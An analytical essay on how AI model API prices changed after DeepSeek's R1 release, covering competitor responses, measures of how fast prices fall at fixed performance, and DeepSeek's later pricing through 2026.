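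The pessimists were wrong about demand. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia took in $44 billion between February and April 2025, and $82 billion over the same three months of 2026. Large buyers also raised their spending forecasts for 2025. Alphabet forecast capital spending of about $75 billion a week after the sell-off, and by October had raised this to $91–93 billion. Meta raised its forecast from $60–65 billion to $70–72 billion.

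Usage on OpenRouter also grew, from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion in the same week a year later and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. The closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23% of that traffic, but the number of tokens they processed still rose almost fortyfold.

The evidence doesn't quite support Taboga's description of this as the "Jevons paradox in practice". OpenRouter is one marketplace, and part of its growth came from winning customers who used to buy elsewhere. Models also improved greatly in those eighteen months, and people began to use them for long tasks that consume far more tokens. Demand for chips might have grown just as fast if prices had not fallen.

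### The price war of May 2024

Sellers had been cutting prices for some time before R1, so not every cut that followed it can be credited to it. In China, DeepSeek itself had started the earlier cuts. On 6 May 2024 it released V2, an ancestor of V3, at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, or about $0.14 and $0.28. Nine days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced input for its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long by 97%, from 20 yuan to 0.5, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent followed the next day.

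V3's promotional price in January 2025 was still 1 and 2 yuan, unchanged from the previous May. American sellers were also cutting prices. Latent.Space's *Why o3-mini had to be free* (2025) mentions a price cut for Google's Gemini Pro in September 2024, four months before R1.

The main moves in the first half of 2025 went in both directions.

| Date | Model | Input / output | Compared with earlier prices | Output price as a multiple of R1's |
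|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 / $4.40 | 93% below o1 | 2.0 |
| 5 February | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 / $0.40 | a third above Gemini 1.5 Flash on short requests | 0.2 |
| 24 February | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3 / $15 | same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.8 |
| 27 February | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | $75 / $150 | 30 and 15 times GPT-4o | 68 |
| 16 March | Baidu Ernie X1 | 2 / 8 yuan | new model | 0.5 |
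| 25 April | Baidu Ernie X1 Turbo | 1 / 4 yuan | half of Ernie X1 | 0.25 |
| 10 June | OpenAI o3 | $2 / $8 | 80% below its April price | 3.7 |

*Prices per million tokens. In China, R1 cost 4 yuan for uncached input and 16 for output.*

### o3-mini

OpenAI's o3-mini was the first response to R1 that customers could buy, and it narrowed the price gap more than any other release. Developers could now get an OpenAI reasoning model for twice the price of R1, whereas o1 cost 27 times as much as R1.

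o3-mini was also good enough to serve as a substitute for many purposes. OpenAI (2025) reported that on its medium setting it matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, o3-mini and o1 both score 141 and R1 scores 139 (*o3-mini*). o3-mini was weaker on factual knowledge, scoring 13.8% on SimpleQA, less than half of R1's score and under a third of o1's (*Reasoning in High Gear*). But it could call outside tools and return structured output, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, noted that it could write up to 100,000 tokens at a time, compared with 8,000 for R1.

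The cut of 93% exaggerates the change, because o3-mini replaced a cheaper model, o1-mini. TestingCatalog puts the saving against that model at 63%.

If OpenAI brought forward the release of o3-mini because of DeepSeek's R1, it can't have moved the date far. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI had done so, and Altman promised on 27 January to "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. But OpenAI had already shown o3-mini in December 2024, and on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that the model was final and would ship in "~a couple of weeks", in a post that Windows Central reproduced. NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* gave the plan as the end of January. The model came out on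 31 January, two weeks after Altman's post.

R1 had a more visible effect on who could use o3-mini for free. Altman announced that people on ChatGPT's free plan would have access to it. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* dates the announcement to 23 January, and Latent.Space called it a surprise. DeepSeek was already offering R1 for free in its own app.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI set o3-mini's API price in response to R1. OpenAI published the price eleven days after R1's, so it had time to lower it. The price of $1.10/$4.40 is almost exactly double R1's $0.55/$2.19, though that could be a coincidence. OpenAI said the price continued a trend, with its price per token down 95% since GPT-4.

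### Sellers that ignored DeepSeek

Google had little to respond to, because it was already selling models at low prices before DeepSeek became famous. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an ordinary chat model, so it competed with V3, and it was cheaper than V3 even at V3's promotional input price. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.075/$0.30 for short requests, had been slightly cheaper still.

Anthropic kept its price at $3/$15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the model could reason at length before answering and so competed more directly with R1 than its predecessor had. In June, Willison (2025) listed the next version, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same price. Customers evidently thought Claude was worth it, perhaps because of its lead in programming. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models still handled about 80% of tokens, although switching to a cheaper model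 on that site takes little effort.

OpenAI went furthest in the other direction, launching two models priced far above R1. GPT-4.5, a very large model without long reasoning, appeared one month after the sell-off at $75/$150. In March OpenAI added o1-pro, a version of o1 that does more computation per answer, to its API at $150/$600, or 274 times R1's output price. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API in July, but it would not have launched either model if it had believed R1 had set a new ceiling on prices. It also did not cut the price of o1, the model that R1 had originally undercut.

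### Baidu

The clearest response to DeepSeek came from the Chinese company Baidu. It advertised its first reasoning model, Ernie X1, as performing on a par with R1 at half the price. The list prices, 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, were exactly half of R1's. Six weeks later, Baidu halved them again with X1 Turbo. It also cut the price of its main chat model by 80% with Ernie 4.5 Turbo. At the launch, its chief executive, Robin Li, complained that DeepSeek's model was slow and prone to making things up.

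Baidu had also cut prices in May 2024, so it may have needed little encouragement to do so again. But this time it named the rival it was targeting and set its price as a fraction of that rival's. No other move in the table has evidence of that kind. In February, Baidu also promised to release the weights of its next models, after Li had defended keeping its models closed for years.

### The o3 cut

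On 10 June OpenAI reduced the price of o3, its best reasoning model at the time, from $10/$40 to $2/$8. Unlike the launch of a small new model, this cut left the product unchanged. In the announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, edwinarbus (2025) wrote "Same exact model—just cheaper" and credited improvements to the software that serves it.

Better software explains how OpenAI could afford the cut, but not why it passed the savings on to customers, which a seller without competition has little reason to do. The software also may not account for the whole 80%. OpenAI had been selling o3 through the API for only eight weeks, and a fivefold fall in serving cost in that time would be remarkable. If the cost fell by less and $8 still covered it, the April price must have included a large markup.

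Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more likely source of the competition than R1. Willison gives its price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for requests of up to 200,000 tokens.

| | Before the cut (input / output) | After the cut (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 as a multiple of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 / 4 | 1.6 / 0.8 |
| o3 as a multiple of R1 | 18 / 18 | 3.6 / 3.7 |

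The cut brought o3 close to the price of Google's model, slightly higher for input and slightly lower for output, and matched the price of OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 exactly. Even so, o3 still cost nearly four times as much as R1. OpenAI priced o3 to compete with Google, though DeepSeek's release of an improved R1 on 28 May, less than two weeks before the cut, may have added to the pressure.

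## How the episode fits the long fall in prices

AI had been getting cheaper for years before R1, so a low price in January 2025 was not surprising in itself. R1 was unusual only if it cost less than the existing trend would have predicted. Researchers measure that trend with the price at fixed performance, the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. They usually give the result as a yearly factor:

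yearly factor = (old price ÷ new price)^(1 ÷ years)

If a price falls from $60 to $0.06 in three years, it has fallen by a factor of 1,000. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so it fell tenfold a year.

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an analysis for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), tracks the real prices of models that reach a given score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a very small Llama model reached the same score for $0.06. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in twenty months, or about 12-fold per year.

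### Other ways to measure the fall

In March 2025 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six benchmarks and many performance levels. For each level, it selected the models that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model had, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. One level was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023 (counting three input tokens for every output token), and in December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat its score for $0.12. The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, whereas using only the first and last prices would give a factor of about 27.

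Erol and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost per correct answer instead of per token. They divided the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, so a model that costs one cent per attempt and is right a quarter of the time costs four cents per correct answer.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2026) measures the cost of running a model through a whole benchmark. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any host charged, taken from archived web pages between April 2024 and November 2025. They then used a regression to estimate how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because buyers would have had no reason to choose it.

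Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 published input prices from 2020 to 2026 into economy, mid-range and flagship tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the mid-range tier.

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | a token, at a fixed MMLU score | 10 times |
| Epoch AI | a token, at fixed scores on six benchmarks | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
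| Erol and colleagues | a correct answer in mathematics | 3.2 times (AIME 2024), 24.5 times (MATH-500) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a full benchmark run, at a fixed score | 5.3 times (science), 11.7 times (contest mathematics) |
| Du | an input token, within a price tier | 1.6 to 1.9 times |

*The figures for Erol and colleagues are as Gundlach and colleagues quote them. The factors for Du are conversions of the half-lives.*

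### Why the estimates differ

Du's figures are the lowest because they don't hold quality fixed. Du sorts models into tiers by price, with economy models below $0.50 and flagships above $5. A model that becomes much cheaper moves into another tier, and its replacement in the old tier may be far better, so the method misses most of what buyers gained. The date also explains only 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-range prices.

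The highest rate, 900-fold per year, is the trend for matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions, and it rests on four models released within seven months of 2024. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and no price in the data fell 900-fold within a year. Phi 4 is again the last data point. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune models to benchmarks, and a small model that only just matches GPT-4o's score may match it on little else.

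Prices also fall faster for recently reached levels of performance than for older ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Epoch AI's median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 a year to 200 when it excluded data from before 2024. An estimate therefore depends on how recently models reached the performance level it tracks.

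The effect of pricing whole tasks rather than tokens is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues give it as one reason their estimates of the fall are lower than Epoch AI's, since newer models write more tokens per question. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the one case of six where the two differed most, the cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token 400-fold. But Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models, which write far more tokens.

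These estimates are all imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for the MIT science estimate runs from a 2.4-fold to an 11.5-fold fall in prices per year. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, the central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall per year, but the interval includes no fall at all. A tenfold fall per year is a reasonable rule of thumb, but R1 could be several times cheaper than that implies without contradicting any established law of how prices fall.

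### Technology or competition?

Prices can fall because models become cheaper to run or because sellers accept smaller markups. An earlier version of the MIT work, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, explains that the difference matters for forecasting because competition can only push a price down to cost, after which further cuts have to come from technology.

To separate the two, they looked at models with open weights. Any host can sell these, so their prices should stay close to cost. In the 2026 version, the price of a fixed score fell 4.6 times a year among open models on science and 4.7 times on contest mathematics. Hardware of a given performance got 30% cheaper a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by that leaves 3.2 and 3.3, which the team attributes to algorithms, meaning every technical improvement outside the hardware. Whatever remains of the overall fall is the estimate for competition:

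- science: 5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition)
- contest mathematics: 11.7 ≈ 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition)

The weak point is the assumption that open models sell close to cost. Hosts charged between $2 and $8 for R1's output in its first two weeks. The team used the cheapest host for each model, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the results make it plausible that algorithms cut costs about threefold a year and that competition contributed substantially to the much larger falls in market prices.

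Du also found a sign of competition in a test for a sudden change in the price trend. The strongest break came in May 2024, when GPT-4o was released and DeepSeek's V2 started a price war in China. Searching many possible dates for the strongest break makes it look more certain than it is, and the data include only 16 prices from before the break. If the break is real, prices began falling faster eight months before R1 was released.

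### R1 against the trend

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024 at $60 per million output tokens. R1 came out 130 days (0.356 years) later. If prices fell tenfold each year, they would fall by a factor of 10^0.356, or about 2.3, over that period.

| Yearly factor | Predicted fall by 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10 (Appenzeller) | 2.3 times |
| 40 (Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions) | 3.7 times |
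| 900 (Epoch AI, steepest trend) | 11 times |
| Actual fall, o1-preview to R1 | 27 times |

R1's price was well below even the steepest trend. Part of the gap may be OpenAI's markup. OpenAI had no rival in reasoning models when it set o1's price, which Appenzeller noted was the same $60 that GPT-3 had cost at launch. Du goes further and argues that R1 proves the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 for input if reasoning were inherently expensive. That is a good argument about reasoning in general, but o1 could still have cost more to run than R1.

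R1 also scored about four points lower than o1 on the science questions, so under Epoch AI's rule it would not have counted as reaching o1's level on that test. It matched o1 on contest mathematics.

The starting price is also debatable. OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, at $12 per million output tokens, and the smaller model was better at contest mathematics. The price at fixed performance is the lowest price for a given score, so the price of o1-preview's level of mathematics was $12 from the first day. The fall from $12 to R1's $2.19 is a factor of 5.5, which is between the predictions for 40 and 900. R1 was still cheap for its date on this measure, but much less extraordinary.

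Annualizing the price drop from o1-preview to R1 gives a fall of about 11,000-fold per year. Starting from 17 December 2024, when the full o1 reached the API at the same price as o1-preview, raises the figure to almost three quadrillion. Both rates assume a steady fall, but the price didn't change until a different company entered the market. The gap between the two companies' prices reflects differences in their markups and costs as well as any progress over time, and extrapolating from a few weeks to a year magnifies all of it.

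### Amodei's cost curve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 fit an existing trend, in which the cost of a given ability fell about fourfold each year. V3 came out well after the American models it resembled and was, he thought, somewhat weaker, so he considered a training cost about eight times lower than theirs normal. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the essay also defended American limits on chip exports to China, so Amodei had reasons to make V3 sound ordinary.

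The argument holds for training if his figures are right. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his figure.

Token prices are easier to test. V3 came out half a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fourfold yearly fall would have roughly halved the price in that time. By Epoch AI's measure, the price fell from $6.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $0.48 for V3, a factor of 12.5, which is much faster than a fourfold yearly fall.

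Other sellers' prices were also far below Amodei's curve. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed Claude's science score in September 2024 at $2.19, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed it in February 2025 at $0.18. A line fitted to Claude and the two Google models, leaving out V3, gives a price of about $0.39 on the day V3 was released. V3's list price was slightly above that, and its promotional price, about $0.18 on the same measure, was less than half of it. The line is weak evidence of a trend because it has only three points, one of them later than V3. Still, Amodei seems to have been right that V3's regular price was not unusually low, even though his curve was much too shallow for prices at that level.

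### DeepSeek's prices after R1

Comparing DeepSeek's later models with its earlier ones is fairer than comparing R1 with o1. In August 2025 DeepSeek replaced V3 and R1 in its API with V3.1, which could answer with or without long reasoning. From 5 September it charged the same price for both modes and ended the night discount. Former V3 customers now paid about 50% more for output, while former R1 customers paid about 25% less. Three weeks later DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut prices by more than half.

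| Date | Model | Input / output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | V3.1 | $0.56 / $1.68 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | $0.28 / $0.42 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 Pro | $1.74 / $3.48 |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro, after a 75% cut | $0.435 / $0.87 |
| 16 August 2026 | V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 / $3.96 |
| | V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 / $1.98 |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 / $1.20 |
| | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 / $0.60 |

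*Prices in US dollars per million tokens, with input not in the cache. R1 cost $0.55 / $2.19.*

A request with 2,000 input and 8,000 output tokens cost $0.019 with R1 and $0.0039 with V3.2-Exp, a stronger model released eight months later. The price fell by a factor of 4.7, which is equivalent to a little under ten times a year. This is a single comparison and assumes that both models write the same amount. But DeepSeek sold both models, so a difference between two companies' markups can't explain the fall.

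V4 Pro broke the pattern of falling prices, launching at $1.74/$3.48, well above R1, according to Apidog's *deepseek v4 api pricing*. DeepSeek also offered a smaller model, V4-Flash, at $0.14/$0.28. V4 Pro was bigger than R1. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion used for each token, compared with 37 billion for R1.

The launch price lasted about a month. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, reported that a permanent 75% discount in May set off a new price war in China, and that by the end of June DeepSeek was planning to charge more at busy times. The planned peak rate for V4 Pro's output was $1.77. When DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak pricing in August, alongside the finished version of V4 Pro, its price page listed the rate as $3.96, more than twice the planned rate.

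Peak hours were 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. At other times prices were half as high, which made V4 Pro's output slightly cheaper than R1's had been and its input slightly more expensive. Beijing Business Today (北京商报, 2026) calculated that even off-peak prices had risen, by 50% for fresh input, 125% for output and 500% for cached input. At peak hours, cached input cost twelve times as much as before.

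The price of cached input matters most to people who run agents, programs in which a model works through a long job in many steps and processes its instructions and earlier work again at each step. A job that uses 10 million cached input tokens, 500,000 uncached ones and 100,000 output tokens would have cost $0.34 with V4 Pro in July and $1.50 at peak hours in late August.

The higher prices lasted about four weeks. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash and announced that from 14 September it would answer requests for V4 Pro with the new model and charge the new model's rates. Franzen (2026), writing for VentureBeat, reports rates of $0.15/$0.60 off-peak and double that at peak. The agent job now cost $0.33 at peak hours, almost exactly what it had cost in July. The new model also scores higher than V4 Pro on DeepSeek's benchmarks.

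DeepSeek could do this because V4.1-Flash is much cheaper to run. It uses only 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, and its record of a conversation takes a quarter of the chip memory the previous generation needed. DeepSeek intended the arrangement to last until it launched a V4.1-Pro, which does not appear in DeepSeek's (2026) list of releases up to 13 November.

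The August price increase is therefore weak evidence that R1's price had been unsustainable. DeepSeek was charging more for a larger and better model during the busiest hours, and within a month it was selling an even better model for less than R1. The increase does show that DeepSeek will raise prices when it can, or when it is short of chips. Developers who had built businesses around the May price had no guarantee that it would last.

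### Cheaper ability, dearer models

From R1 to V4.1-Flash, a span of 20 months, DeepSeek's output price fell by a factor of 1.8 at peak hours and 3.7 off-peak, or only 1.4 to 2.2 per year. Most of the progress went into making the model better rather than making the same model cheaper, and list prices don't measure improvements in quality.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper to reach. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, setting the record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 on ARC-AGI at its highest effort setting.

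Some of the measured progress in AI comes from higher spending. Among the most cost-efficient models, science scores improved only about half as fast once the MIT team held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference for contest mathematics and software repair. The team suggests that much of the improvement there came from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better without making each answer more expensive.

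Whether falling prices lower a customer's bill depends on which models the customer buys. A company that uses AI to sort invoices needs only a fixed level of quality, so it can switch to a cheaper model each year and pay less. But a company that always buys the strongest model may pay more every year, even if the price per token never rises. For example, if a token costs half as much but the new model writes five times as many, the bill is two and a half times as large.
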